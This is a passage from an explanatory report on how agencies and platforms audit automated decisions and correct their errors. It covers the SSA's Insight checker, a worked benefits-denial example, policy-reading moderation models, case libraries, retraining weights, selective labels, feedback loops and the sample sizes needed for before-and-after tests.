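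The Board has since reported that more than one official now calculates the accuracy rate and that judges must say in writing whether they accept the attorneys' feedback. As of October 2024, the status notes in GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023) still listed all four of its recommendations as open.

### Software that checks people's drafts

At the SSA, people draft decisions and the Insight program checks them for about 30 quality issues. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022), Insight extracts the findings and reasoning from a draft, retrieves facts about the claimant from the agency's records, and uses fixed rules and machine learning to look for problems. For example, it can compare the claimant's date of birth with an age-related regulation that the draft cites. It doesn't recommend how to fix the problems it finds.

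Insight depends on the SSA's unusually structured policy. Each disability decision must follow the same five steps in the same order, so the software can look for specific findings in specific places. This structure is also well suited to catching the kinds of mistakes that the agency's appeals office had found. Nearly all were inadvertent, and many probably came from shortcuts that let adjudicators skip steps. Software can detect a missing step more easily than a misjudgment of a claimant's pain.

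The SSA began with a voluntary trial of Insight among appeals staff in early 2017. The software didn't slow their work, and a large majority of survey respondents found its feedback accurate and easy to interpret. The agency gave it to all appeals staff later that year and to hearing offices in late 2018. The agency's internal studies associate Insight with more corrections during drafting, better detection of problems on appeal and faster work.

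These findings are encouraging, but weaker than the evidence from the Board of Veterans' Appeals. Glaze and colleagues acknowledge that formal evaluations of Insight's effect on accuracy and remands "have been limited". Gerald Ray, one of the coauthors, was a senior official in the appeals office that developed Insight. Staff who choose to use a checking tool may be more careful than those who don't, which would make the tool look more effective than it is.

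The SSA could settle the question by hiding Insight's flags on a random selection of drafts and comparing how often those decisions and the rest were later sent back. The test would also capture any harm from automation bias, since adjudicators who can see Insight's results may stop looking for problems it can't detect when it flags nothing.

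## How are audit findings turned into corrections?

An agency can reverse a wrong decision as soon as an audit confirms it. Correcting the system takes longer, because someone first has to find out why it went wrong and choose a repair that fits the cause. A full correction has eight steps:

1. Record the policy version in force, and the versions of the prompt, code and model.
2. Name the cause of the error.
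3. Write the corrected decision with its reason.
4. Choose what to change.
5. Test the change on old cases and new ones.
6. Release it to a small share of cases first.
7. Reopen past cases with the same fault.
8. Draw a fresh sample.

### Tracing one wrong denial

Suppose the invented agency audits 400 of the 20,000 denials it issued in May and finds 40 wrong. One of the 40 wrongly denied claimants had quit her job after a 30% pay cut, which is good cause under the policy. The system denied her claim and gave the reason "no pay cut shown".

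The auditors open the inputs the agency stored that day and find that the field for her earlier wages is blank, although the agency's wage database held the record. Her employer had changed its registration number after a takeover, and the software searched only for the new number.

To confirm the cause, engineers rerun the claim with the missing wages filled in and the prompt, code and model unchanged. If the system now approves the claim, the blank field caused the denial. If it doesn't, they can test another possible cause, for example by replacing the prompt's paraphrase of the rule with the policy's exact wording. They should run each version several times, since a language model may give different answers to the same input.

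An expert then writes the corrected decision in a form that someone else can check: "Approve. Weekly pay fell from $1,000 to $700, a cut of 30%. Policy version 4, good cause (b)." A bare "approve" would be less useful, because a model trained on it might learn that a blank wage field is a reason to approve.

### Matching causes to remedies

| Cause | Typical sign | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous policy text | Experts disagree with each other as well as with the system | The policy text |
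| Missing evidence | Experts found a fact that never reached the system | The data source, or the procedure for requesting evidence |
| Coding fault | The same wrong sum or misread field recurs in every affected case | The code |
| Badly set threshold | Errors cluster near a cut-off score, mostly in one direction | The threshold |
| Misleading prompt | The system decides correctly when it gets the policy's own words | The prompt |
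| Gap in training data | Inputs and instructions are right, but the model fails on an unusual kind of case | The training data, followed by retraining |

The woman's claim belongs in the second row. Of the 400 sampled denials, 30 had a blank wage field, and 12 of those 30 were wrong. This suggests that about 1,500 denials across the month had a blank field and about 600 of those were wrong. The agency can count the blank fields exactly by searching its stored inputs. The 600 is an estimate, and the true figure could be from about 350 to 1,000.

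Retraining would not fix this error, because none of the 1,500 files shows whether the person had a pay cut. Without that fact, the model cannot distinguish the 600 people who had one from the 900 who didn't. Denying them all is still the most accurate single answer, since approving them all would fix 600 wrong denials but create 900 wrong approvals.

The agency should instead make the software search for former registration numbers too. The search will probably fail again for a different reason, so the agency should also send any claim with a blank wage field to an officer, who asks the claimant for payslips. The federal audits of unemployment claims found many similar errors, in which states followed a procedure that could not have revealed the mistake.

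### How Pinterest sorts recurring errors

Pinterest's experts sort widely seen posts that keep appearing as violations by whether they reflect an unclear policy, a new kind of abuse or a false detection. Each of these needs a different repair.

A model might flag a popular post that advertises pills under an unfamiliar slang name. If the pills are illegal drugs, the model was right, and the platform has to start looking for the new name. If the slang refers to a brand of sweets, the model made a mistake, and staff should add the post to the gold set and improve the prompt. If the pills are a legal supplement that the policy doesn't mention, the policy's authors have to decide whether to allow them.

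If staff misdiagnose an error, they are likely to correct the wrong thing. If they treated the supplement as a false detection, they would adjust the prompt to fit one expert's opinion, and human reviewers would still have an unclear rule. The two problems can be hard to tell apart. Dobi and colleagues report that the model's false detections are rarely harmless posts and usually fall close to the limit of what the policy allows.

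Pinterest's staff can investigate a recurring error by searching the records they keep for every sampled item. A benefits agency could copy the method, but it would need extra categories for missing evidence and coding faults. It would also have to categorize wrong approvals, because Pinterest's procedure covers only posts that the model flagged.

### Editing the text that a model reads

A conventional classifier learns the policy's limits from thousands of labelled examples, without access to the policy itself, so a new rule requires new examples and more training. A language model that reads the policy alongside each case can apply an edited rule to the next case.

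OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) set out an early procedure for this:

1. Policy experts label a small set of examples.
2. GPT-4 reads the policy and labels the same examples without seeing the experts' answers.
3. Where the answers differ, the experts ask GPT-4 for its reasons, look for ambiguity in the policy and clarify the text.

The experts repeat the second and third steps until they are satisfied. Search Engine Journal described one case in which GPT-4's explanation revealed that it had not counted property theft as non-violent harm under a particular clause. OpenAI claimed that the method cut policy development from months to hours. A platform can rewrite its own rules this way, but an agency that applies a statute can usually change only its guidance and prompts.

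Developers have since trained models specifically for this task. In October 2025, OpenAI released two versions of gpt-oss-safeguard, which anyone can download and run. The model takes a policy and a piece of content, and returns a decision with its reasoning. *PolicyGuard* (2026) uses the smaller version to look for information that should stay private in what programmers send to AI coding tools. An organisation configures the check entirely through a policy file.

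OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) tested the models under several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the experts' labels for every policy. The larger model scored 46.3%, the general model that OpenAI built it from scored 32.5%, and an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, scored 52.2%. The scores look low partly because the test is strict. If the test had used ten policies and the errors were independent, a score of 46.3% would mean about 93% accuracy on each policy.

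OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate than a model that reasons from a written policy. Having a model read the policy for every item is also slow and takes a lot of computing power. Safety reasoning used as much as 16% of the computing in some of OpenAI's launches, so the company uses small classifiers to select the content that needs a closer look.

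Software can also write prompt edits. In automatic prompt optimisation, a program picks a few mistakes at random, asks a language model to explain them and rewrite the prompt, and keeps the version that scores best on labelled cases. *Promptimizer* (Wang, Yurechko and Zhang, 2025) warns that the resulting prompts can be hard to understand, and that some programs overfit by adding each mistake to the prompt as an example.

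Their alternative divides the prompt into a description, rules for what to catch, rules for what to leave alone, and four examples. The user chooses which mistakes matter most. The software then summarises what those mistakes have in common, finds the most closely related rule and suggests changes to it. All 16 participants in a laboratory test preferred this to the automatic method for revising a filter, and it performed about as well. They were building personal social media filters, a much less demanding task than applying a benefits policy. But a change to one rule would also be easier for an agency's lawyers to check.

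### When definitions change the explanation more than the decision

An edited prompt doesn't always improve a model's judgment. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) audited how eight AI systems and an older moderation service handled 300 posts containing slurs that some members of the targeted communities have reclaimed as expressions of pride or friendship. For each post, at least five community members had judged whether the use was reclaimed or derogatory.

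The researchers then gave six of the systems an additional explanation of what counts as reclaimed use. Two others, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, used categories fixed in training, and their output did not depend on the prompt. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post as harmful, and an operator could not have corrected this with written instructions. Chance and Chang conclude that only systems with the policy in the prompt could be steered.

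With steering, F1 for identifying reclaimed use rose for four systems and fell for two. About 59% of the posts contained reclaimed use, so always answering "reclaimed" would have been about 59% accurate. Only two systems exceeded that accuracy, and only when given the definitions.

The definitions had a clearer effect on the explanations. Words such as "identity", "camaraderie" and "pride" became prominent after the researchers used them in the prompt. Terms from the definition of reclaimed use even appeared in explanations of why a post was derogatory. Chance and Chang argue that the definitions changed how the models justified decisions more than how they made them. This is a judgment, since the study has no common scale for comparing changes in wording with changes in decisions.

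Auditors should look beyond the score, because a correction can raise it and still make some errors more likely. ShieldGemma gives each post a probability of breaking the policy. After the researchers added a sentence permitting reclaimed use, its F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64. But the average probability fell for both reclaimed posts (by 0.13) and derogatory ones (by 0.06). The edit worked much like a higher threshold and made the system more likely to miss real abuse.

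The audit used one prompting strategy and older models such as GPT-4o. The two prompts also differed in more than their definitions. Only the longer one told models to assume, as the human annotators had, that the author belonged to the community. Some of the improvement may have come from that assumption.

A post often doesn't reveal who wrote it, and as with the missing wage record, no definition can supply that fact. Chance and Chang suggest that human reviewers handle cases that depend on the speaker's identity, and that the affected communities help write the policy.

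### Correcting a library of past decisions

A system can also decide new cases by comparing them with old ones. *CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu. A model turns each post into a structured summary that keeps the phrases most relevant to the policy. The system then finds the 16 most similar posts in a library of 40,000 decided cases.

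Each of the 16 cases votes for its own label if it is similar enough to the new post. The required similarity varies by case and is higher for cases whose harmful meaning is only implied. The label with the most votes wins. If no case is similar enough to vote, the post goes to a human reviewer.

Moderators correct the system by changing the library, without retraining a model or editing a prompt. When a rule changes, they use keyword and similarity searches to find the affected cases, then update their labels and reasons. They also keep a versioned list of changes so they can undo them.

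New cases from live moderation first go into a separate store. Moderators check a sample from each batch, and the batch can enter the library only if they agree with at least 95% of the sampled labels. Otherwise, it stays in the store for correction and another review.

This rule limits errors but still lets some wrong cases in, and each one can influence many later decisions. The benefits agency's system is 96.4% accurate overall, so a mixed batch of its decisions would usually pass, even though one denial in ten is wrong. A batch containing only denials would usually fail, so an agency that used this rule should apply it separately to denials and approvals.

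To test a policy change, Lu and colleagues added four exemptions to a policy on hostility between men and women. One exemption was for purely educational legal information. Together, the four exemptions changed the correct labels of 10,000 of the 50,000 posts in the dataset. The figures below are averages across four levels of risk.

| System | Precision before | Precision after | Recall before | Recall after |
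|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CaseLaw | 84.6% | 82.9% | 83.9% | 82.8% |
| Class-RAG, an earlier system with a case library | 79.5% | 66.0% | 78.6% | 66.1% |
| Fine-tuned language model | 77.2% | 65.1% | 76.6% | 65.6% |

CaseLaw had the advantage of updated labels in its library, and Lu and colleagues don't report retraining the fine-tuned model on those labels. Retraining would probably have reduced that model's losses. The result is good evidence that updating the library can adapt CaseLaw to a policy change, but weaker evidence that this works better than retraining a model.

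The mix of cases in the library also affects performance. When the most common label had eight times as many cases as the rarest, average F1 fell from 83.8% to 69.3%. It fell almost as far when three-quarters of the cases belonged to groups of near-duplicates. An agency that added hundreds of similar corrected denials after an audit could therefore make its other decisions worse.

### Retraining on corrected decisions

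Retraining makes sense when the model has the right evidence and instructions but still gets a type of case wrong. In the simplest method, engineers replace the wrong outcomes with reference decisions and train the model on the corrected cases. They also have to include cases the system got right, because if every training example were a wrong denial, the model could score perfectly by approving everyone.

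Training adjusts a model to reduce its *loss*, a penalty for wrong answers. If the audit deliberately sampled more errors, each case's loss needs a weight that reflects its chance of selection:

training loss = Σ(ℓᵢ ÷ πᵢ) ÷ Σ(1 ÷ πᵢ)

ℓᵢ is the model's loss on case *i*, measured against the corrected decision, and πᵢ is the chance that the case entered the audit. These are the same weights that auditors use to estimate an error rate. On average, a case with a 5% chance of selection contributes 0.05 × 20 = 1 times its loss, the same as if the agency had audited every case.

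In the agency's risk-weighted sample of 100 marked and 100 unmarked denials, 28% were wrong, compared with 10% of all denials. If the model trained on this sample without weights, the share of wrong denials in its training data would be almost three times too high, and it could start approving people the policy excludes. The danger is greatest when the risk score used information missing from the model's inputs, because the model then can't distinguish the oversampled claims from ordinary ones. Counting each marked denial 20 times and each unmarked denial 180 times restores the true proportion.

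The weights also magnify mistakes in the reference decisions. One wrong label among the unmarked denials counts as 180 wrong labels, so experts should double-check those cases first. Engineers can cap the largest weights, but this brings back some of the bias.

#### Pairs of wrong and corrected decisions

If a language model writes reasons for its decisions, engineers can train it on pairs of answers to the same claim. One answer might be "Deny: hourly rate unchanged" and the other "Approve: weekly earnings fell by a third". Preference training makes the model more likely to produce the second answer and less likely the first. The training set also needs claims where weekly earnings did not fall and denial is correct, or the model may simply learn to prefer approval.

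*Shieldstral* (2026) uses a related method to teach a small moderation model to tell similar rules apart. A language model rewrites a harmless text so that it breaks one rule but not a closely related one. The training data pairs the new text with a question about each rule, and the correct answer is "yes" for the broken rule and "no" for the other. Shieldstral reached an F1 of 91.3% on a test of unfamiliar categories. These categories were designed separately from the training ones, but language models also wrote the test cases, so real posts may be harder.

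#### Training a model to apply a written policy

OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner by giving a model policies and cases and rewarding it when its decisions matched those of human experts. This was meant to teach the model how to apply a policy, so that staff could later edit the policy's text without retraining the model. OpenAI says it can now update policies faster than it could retrain a classifier.

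An agency could use its audited cases for the same kind of training. It would still have to check the model's reasons, because rewarding the right decision doesn't guarantee a sound explanation. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning may include language that doesn't reflect the policy the model was given.

#### Filling a gap with synthetic examples

*Summarize, Judge, Refine* (Ahmed, Qin and Huang, 2026) divides ad moderation between two models to make retraining easier. One describes an ad and the page it links to, and the other reads the descriptions and decides whether the ad is misleading. When the policy changes, engineers can retrain just the second model, which works with text alone. The researchers, who work at Meta, say retraining a single model that handles everything typically takes weeks.

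Written descriptions are also easier to alter than videos. Given an honest advertisement and the policy, a third model writes a description of the advertisement with a false promise added, creating an example of a violation. For misleading advertisements, a decision model trained with no real violations came within 0.2% of the F1 achieved with the full data. A benefits agency could similarly create examples of rare claims, such as those from people paid in a foreign currency.

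The result covers only one policy, and the same model wrote and labelled the examples, so any misreading of the policy would carry over into the training data. The division also has a weakness when a description leaves out an important detail, because retraining the decision model can't recover that detail, just as it can't recover a missing wage record.

### Choosing between the routes

| Change | Typical speed | Reach | Main risk | Ease of reversal |
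|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy text | Hours on a platform, often months for a public rule | All decisions under the rule, including those made by people | Unintended effects on cases the authors didn't consider | Easy on a platform, slow for a public rule |
| Prompt | Hours | Every case that uses the prompt | Changes to how the model reads other rules | Easy |
| Code or data source | Days to weeks | Every case that uses that part of the system | Faults in other programs that rely on it | Usually easy |
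| Threshold | Minutes | Cases near the cut-off | More errors in the other direction | Easy |
| Case library | Hours to days | Cases similar to those changed | Too many similar cases dominating the votes | Easy with saved versions |
| Retraining | Weeks | Potentially every case | Unexpected changes in unrelated decisions | Easy only if the old model is still available |

These times are rough estimates. The fastest figures for policies and prompts rely on OpenAI's account of its own method and exclude the expert review an agency would need. An agency should consider the cause of an error before the speed of a correction. Setting a new threshold takes minutes, for example, but won't fix an error caused by a missing document.

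Where more than one route would work, the choice depends partly on how often the policy changes. A trained classifier suits a stable policy with many labelled cases, while a model that reads the policy, or a case library, suits rules that change often. Majumdar and colleagues found that, at their best, written instructions and past examples worked about equally well on Bluesky posts, so neither is an obvious default. An organisation can also combine routes. OpenAI's 2023 procedure allowed a developer to use GPT-4's labels to train a smaller, cheaper model, although that model would need retraining whenever the policy changed.

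### Testing and releasing the change

The agency first tests its repaired wage search on the 30 audited denials with a blank field. The 12 wrong ones should become approvals and the other 18 should remain denials. It then tests the search on the remaining audited denials and a sample of approvals, where the wage record was already complete. Any change in those decisions is a side effect that engineers need to explain. Finally, it tests the search on new claims that nobody used to design the repair.

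Pinterest similarly requires expert review and a gold-set test for every change to a labelling prompt or policy. Dobi and colleagues say this adds work but prevents unnoticed shifts in the results.

Next, the agency can run the new search alongside the old one without letting it affect any decisions. If nothing goes wrong, it can use the new search for a random 5% of claims, which would include about 75 a month of the kind that used to end in a denial with a blank field. Because the claims are chosen at random, staff can compare the old and new versions on similar claims.

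During a slow release, the old search continues to cause about 600 wrong denials a month. Until the repair is ready for everyone, the agency should send claims with a blank wage field to officers instead of denying them. OpenAI often launches a model with strict safety policies and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks, but a strict start in a benefits system would leave eligible people without money.

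### Reopening past cases

The audit found 12 people harmed by the missing wage records, but many more were not in the sample. Suppose the fault began with a software update on 1 January. At 1,500 denials a month with a blank wage field, the agency has about 7,500 denials to reopen by the end of May, and around 3,000 of them are probably wrong. If it corrected only the audited cases, almost everyone wrongly denied would still be without the benefit.

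The agency can find these denials by searching its stored inputs for the blank field. It should then decide each one again under the policy in force on the original date.

Other faults leave no such mark in the records. If a prompt misstated a rule, engineers may have to rerun every denial made with that prompt, using the corrected version, and give experts the ones that change. Because the model's answers vary, some denials would change even without the correction, so engineers should also rerun the old prompt for comparison. For a narrower fault, they could search for claims similar to the known errors, as Xiaohongshu's moderators do when a rule changes.

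Pinterest faces a simpler version of this task. When it confirms that its labelling model was biased, it recalculates the published figures for the affected days. A benefits agency has to contact people and pay them, and the unemployment audits showed that finality rules and unfiled weekly claims can block payment. The agency should tell people about the mistake and, if the law allows, let them claim for the missing weeks.

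The last step is to audit a new sample of decisions made after the repair. Fixing the wage search should cut the share of wrong denials from 10% to about 7%, but comparing two samples of 400 would miss a drop that small more often than not. The agency should therefore draw an additional sample from the claims that the old search would have left blank. About 40% of the denials in that group used to be wrong, so even a small sample would show whether the repair had worked.

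## How can corrections fail, and how is success tested?

A correction can pass every test its engineers run and still leave most wrong decisions in place. This can happen when they build or test it on cases that differ from those the system later decides. Appeals provide training cases without an audit, but those cases are unrepresentative.

### Training on appealed cases

The hypothetical agency reverses 600 denials a month on appeal, while its audit of 400 finds 40 wrong denials. But it most needs to fix the errors behind the other 1,400 wrong denials, which nobody appealed. The reversed denials resemble the unappealed ones only if the decision to appeal is unrelated to the kind of error.

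The reason given for a decision can affect whether a claimant appeals. A claimant told "no pay cut shown" can find a payslip and appeal, but one told "hourly rate unchanged" may accept the decision, because the hourly rate is unchanged and only the weekly earnings fell.

| Cause of the wrong denial | Total | Reversed on appeal | Never appealed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Missing wage record | 600 | 380 | 220 |
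| Hours cut, hourly rate unchanged | 500 | 20 | 480 |
| Other | 900 | 200 | 700 |
| Total | 2,000 | 600 | 1,400 |

With these figures, missing wage records make up 63% of the reversals but only 16% of the remaining errors. The hourly-rate mistake causes a third of the remaining errors, but the training set has only 20 examples of it.

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this difficulty, using the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases them. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D’Amour, 2025) describes the same problem in small loans. D’Amour could look up whether the borrower repaid when software would have refused a loan that officers had approved, but there was no repayment record when the software would have approved a loan that officers had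 refused.

A benefits agency is better placed than a lender to check its denials, because whether a claimant qualified depends on the evidence and the policy. An expert can therefore judge at any time whether an unappealed denial was correct, and auditing a random sample of cases provides labels for denials that were never appealed.

Without an audit, engineers might label every unappealed denial as correct in the training data. Suppose the system denies 10,000 people who have a legal adviser and 10,000 who don't, and 1,000 denials in each group are wrong. If 500 of the wrongly denied people with advisers appeal and win, but only 100 of those without advisers do, the training data will show error rates of 5% and 1%, even though the true rate is 10% in both groups. A model trained on this data would partly learn to predict who appeals, instead of which denials are wrong.

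Training only on the appealed cases can be worse, because it can reverse the pattern a model should learn. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) reports this in three models that read electrocardiograms. The models were trained on patients whom doctors had chosen for an invasive heart test, to predict which of them would need a stent or bypass. They scored 0.740 to 0.770 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Among untested patients, they scored 0.381 to 0.478 at predicting serious heart problems within 30 days, which is worse than chance.

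The proposed explanation is that doctors seldom test someone with a normal ECG unless something else worries them, such as severe symptoms. Among tested patients, a normal ECG can therefore be associated with disease, and a model that has only the ECG learns to treat a normal one as a warning sign. The two sets of scores measure different outcomes, since untested patients have no test result. But models trained on kinds of heart attack that are visible on an ECG still scored from 0.680 to 0.709, which supports the explanation.

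Appeals could mislead the agency in the same way:

| | Clear grounds for denial in the file | Doubtful file |
|---|---:|---:|
| Denials | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong denials | 100 | 300 |
| Appeals against wrong denials | 60 | 100 |
| Appeals against correct denials | 10 | 200 |
| Share of all denials that were wrong | 10% | 30% |
| Share of appealed denials that were wrong | 86% | 33% |

People with a clear case against them rarely appeal unless they know their file contains an error, so a model trained on the appeals would wrongly learn that the clearest denials are the least reliable.

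Weighting the appeals may not help, because the agency would have to guess each claimant's chance of appealing, and for some claimants that chance may be zero. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that the usual corrections assume every case could have entered the labelled data, which is rarely reasonable when earlier decisions determine the labels.

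### Feedback loops

In a feedback loop, a system's own decisions determine which cases people examine next, and the results go back into the system. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models software that sends a police officer to one of two districts each day. The software picks each district with probability proportional to the crimes already recorded there, and the officer adds any crime they find to the record.

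Suppose the officer has a 10% chance of finding a crime in the first district and an 11% chance in the second. In the long run, virtually all patrols go to the second, because more visits produce more recorded crimes, which lead to more visits. If the two rates are equal, the long-run split of patrols depends on the starting records and luck, so the software never detects that the districts are the same.

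Residents' crime reports weaken the loop because they don't depend on where the officer goes. The second district has 52% of the crime. According to the formula Ensign and colleagues derive, it would get 54% of patrols if residents' reports had half the weight in the data, and 62% if they had a tenth.

An agency would create a similar loop if it chose which claims to audit by counting the errors it had already found in each category. It can avoid this by dividing each category's errors by the number of checks made there, and by always reserving some random checks for every category.

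Retraining can also reinforce a model's mistakes. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove that a model retrained only on the people it accepts can end up as far from the right answer as its settings allow. In lending terms, their example is a model that accepts only a tenth of applicants, although everyone would repay. All its borrowers repay, so retraining strengthens the rule that excludes everyone else. With complete data, the model would have dropped the rule. The example is a worst case built for a proof, so it doesn't show how often real systems go wrong.

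Language models can follow past decisions without retraining if the system shows them similar cases. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, tested this with refund and claim requests under paraphrases of nine real policies, including Steam's refund rules and Apple's warranty. They chose 65 borderline requests that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved on some tries and denied on others. With each request, they showed the model three past cases, each a near-copy of the request with a few facts changed.

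Switching the three recorded decisions from denial to approval, with the request and policy unchanged, raised DeepSeek's approval rate by 41.7 percentage points and GPT-5.6 Luna's by 32.7. If an agency stored every new decision as a precedent, one wrong denial could lead to similar ones, each supporting the next. Yao and colleagues tested single decisions, so they did not observe this loop directly. The effect also depended on how closely the past cases matched the request. It fell to 9.0 points, with a confidence interval that reached zero, when the past cases were near-copies of a different request.

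### Learning from mistaken corrections

The corrections may be wrong. Even if experts judge 95% of the month's denials correctly, almost a third of their corrections (900 of 2,800) will be mistakes, and a model trained on them would learn to approve people the policy excludes. If a second, equally accurate expert independently rechecked the flagged files and the agency kept only the corrections both experts supported, about 1,805 of the 1,900 good corrections would remain, but only 45 of the 900 bad ones. More of the bad ones would remain if both experts misread the policy in the same way.

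Yao and colleagues tested an automated version of this check, in which a model decides each stored case again before the system uses it. They flipped a quarter of the stored decisions at random. Without the check, these records shifted new decisions by an estimated 18.3 points toward the false labels. When they flipped the cases most likely to be retrieved, the shift was 40.2 points. With the check, it was under 10 points in both tests. But the checking models made mistakes of their own, and on the measure that counted those mistakes, the check missed the researchers' target of a 70% reduction.

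Correct precedents can mislead too. DeepSeek approved 55.1% of the borderline requests when it had no past cases and 44.1% when it had three correctly recorded approvals. The drop was about the same for requests that human annotators would have approved as for those they would have denied. Borderline requests may look weaker beside cases that clearly qualify. An agency that filled its case library with wrongful denials corrected to approvals might see more denials of borderline claims, so it should compare the system's decisions with and without the new cases.

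### Fitting the audit instead of the policy

A model trained on all 400 audited denials can score perfectly on them by memorising the 40 corrections. It could still repeat the agency's other 1,960 wrong denials from that month, which would leave the live error rate almost unchanged.

Prompts can also overfit, even without memorising anything. Suppose engineers try 20 prompts on the same 400 denials, each prompt has a true accuracy of 90%, and their mistakes are independent. The best of the 20 will score about 93% on average, just by luck. Prompts for the same task usually share many mistakes, so the effect would normally be smaller, but it grows with the number of prompts tried.

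Pinterest's engineers repeatedly edit a prompt and test it on the gold set until it reaches a chosen standard. The GPT-5 prompts that Tian and colleagues compared with human reviewers came from this process, so the prompts' scores on the same gold set may be somewhat inflated. Pinterest's separate test on newly added items partly guards against this, provided engineers haven't already used those items to improve the prompt.

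Appeals may expose overfitting. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* notes that tuning a system to a known audit set can make the audit underestimate wrong removals, which is one reason reversals on appeal may exceed the audit's upper limit.

### Fixing one category and damaging another

Suppose engineers leave the agency's wage search broken and add a line to the prompt telling the model to focus on pay and accept the claimant's own figures.

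| Errors in a month | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wrong denials, missing wage record | 600 | 60 |
| Wrong denials, hours cut | 500 | 500 |
| Wrong denials, unsafe workplace | 100 | 250 |
| Wrong denials, other | 800 | 790 |
| Wrong approvals | 1,600 | 1,900 |
| Total | 3,600 | 3,500 |

Total errors fall, and wrong denials fall by a fifth. But the model now gives too little weight to reasons for quitting that don't involve pay, and it approves some people whose pay was never cut. The agency would discover this only if it reported wrong approvals and wrong denials separately for each category.

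An average can also hide a larger drop for one label. *Case as Judge* (2026) reports that when the labels in Xiaohongshu's case library were out of balance, average F1 fell by 14.5 points, but recall for the worst-affected label fell by 25.2 points, from 76.6% to 51.4%.

Testing each category separately also makes a false alarm more likely. If an agency tests 20 unaffected categories at the usual 5% level, it has about a 64% chance of finding at least one apparent change. The agency should decide in advance which categories could block a release, and treat an unexpected change in any other category as a reason to audit more cases from that category.

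### Lowering the overturn rate without correcting anything

If an agency rewards staff for a low overturn rate, the rate may fall without decisions getting better. If appeals staff granted 300 of the 1,000 appeals instead of 600, the overturn rate would fall from 60% to 30%. The system would still wrongly deny 2,000 people a month, and 300 people who should have won their appeals would lose them.

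*Accounting for Trust and Safety* points out that EU reporting rules don't define accuracy, so a platform could report its accuracy as the share of its decisions that complaints didn't overturn. Rejecting more complaints would then raise the published figure. The paper doesn't claim that any platform has done this.

The agency can detect the problem by having experts decide a random sample of refused appeals again without knowing the original outcome. After the change above, 300 of the 700 refusals would be wrong, so even a sample of 50 would contain about 21 mistakes.

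Engineers could cause a subtler version by training the system to avoid reversals. In the earlier example, half of the wrongly denied people with advisers appealed, compared with a tenth of those without. If the system moved 500 wrong denials from people with advisers to people without them, reversals would fall from 600 to 400, but there would still be 2,000 wrong denials. Random audits would catch this because they don't depend on who appeals.

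### Holding cases back

A holdout is a set of audited cases that nobody uses to design the correction. The agency could set aside a random 100 of its 400 audited denials before anyone looks for causes, and expect about 10 of those 100 to be wrong. If the repair corrected 28 of the 30 wrong denials the engineers had studied but only 3 of the 10 in the holdout, it would mostly have fitted the cases they studied.

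Very similar claims should stay on the same side of the split. Otherwise, a repair that works for only one employer could pass because that employer's former staff appear on both sides. A holdout also becomes less reliable with reuse, because engineers fit the repair to it a little more each time they check their score on it and revise the repair. The agency therefore needs new holdout cases from later audits.

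Ten wrong denials are enough to show that a repair works only on the examples used to make it, but too few to measure a modest improvement. They also come from before the release, so they can't show whether the repair works on new claims in the live system.

### How many cases a before-and-after test needs

The direct test is to audit a random sample of denials from before the release and another from after it. If the repair cuts the error rate from 10% to 7%, the number of cases in each sample should be:

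cases ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

cases ≈ 7.84 × (0.0900 + 0.0651) ÷ 0.03² ≈ 1,350

Here, p₁ and p₂ are the error rates before and after the correction. The 1.96 gives the test at most a 5% chance of reporting a change that didn't happen, and the 0.84 gives it an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real, known as 80% power. The agency would need about 2,700 expert decisions in all.

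With 200 denials in each sample, the experts would find about 20 errors before the correction and 14 after. The margin of error on the difference would be about 5.5 percentage points either way, so the result would be consistent with anything from a 2.5-point rise in the error rate to an 8.5-point fall. The test would detect the improvement less than one time in five.

A large sample after the release can't make up for a small one before it. If the agency had audited only 400 denials beforehand, it would have about a 50% chance of detecting the fall even if it audited every new denial. The agency can still enlarge the earlier sample if it has kept the records.

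The claims may also change between the two periods. A large factory closure would bring in many simple claims and could lower the error rate without any repair. Comparing the old and new versions during a gradual release avoids this problem. But at a 5% release, the new version would issue only about 1,000 denials a month, so the agency would need about six weeks to collect 1,350.

### Running both versions on the same cases

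The agency can often get an answer with far fewer expert decisions by running the old and new versions on the same 100,000 claims. Suppose the two versions disagree on 800 of them.

| | New version right | Old version right | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Old version denied, new version approved | 660 | 40 | 700 |
| Old version approved, new version denied | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Total | 700 | 100 | 800 |

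The new version makes 600 fewer mistakes. Its wrong denials fall to 1,400 out of 19,400, or about 7%. As in the test of staff against the system, experts need to decide only the cases where the two versions disagree. The errors that both versions share cancel out because the versions are compared on the same cases, whereas in two separate samples those errors would add random variation.

Experts reviewing a random 100 of the 800 disagreements would find the new version right about 87 or 88 times. The 95% interval for the improvement would be roughly 470 to 680 fewer mistakes a month.

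Such a sample would include only about 12 of the claims that only the new version denied, so the agency should draw 50 claims from each row and weight the results. It would then find that about 30 of the 50 new denials were wrong, which engineers should fix before release. Running the versions only on claims the old version denied would miss all of these errors.

Comparing the old and new versions measures the change in errors but not how many remain, so the agency still needs its ordinary audit. Some disagreements between the versions may also be random, which the agency can check by running the old version more than once on the same cases.

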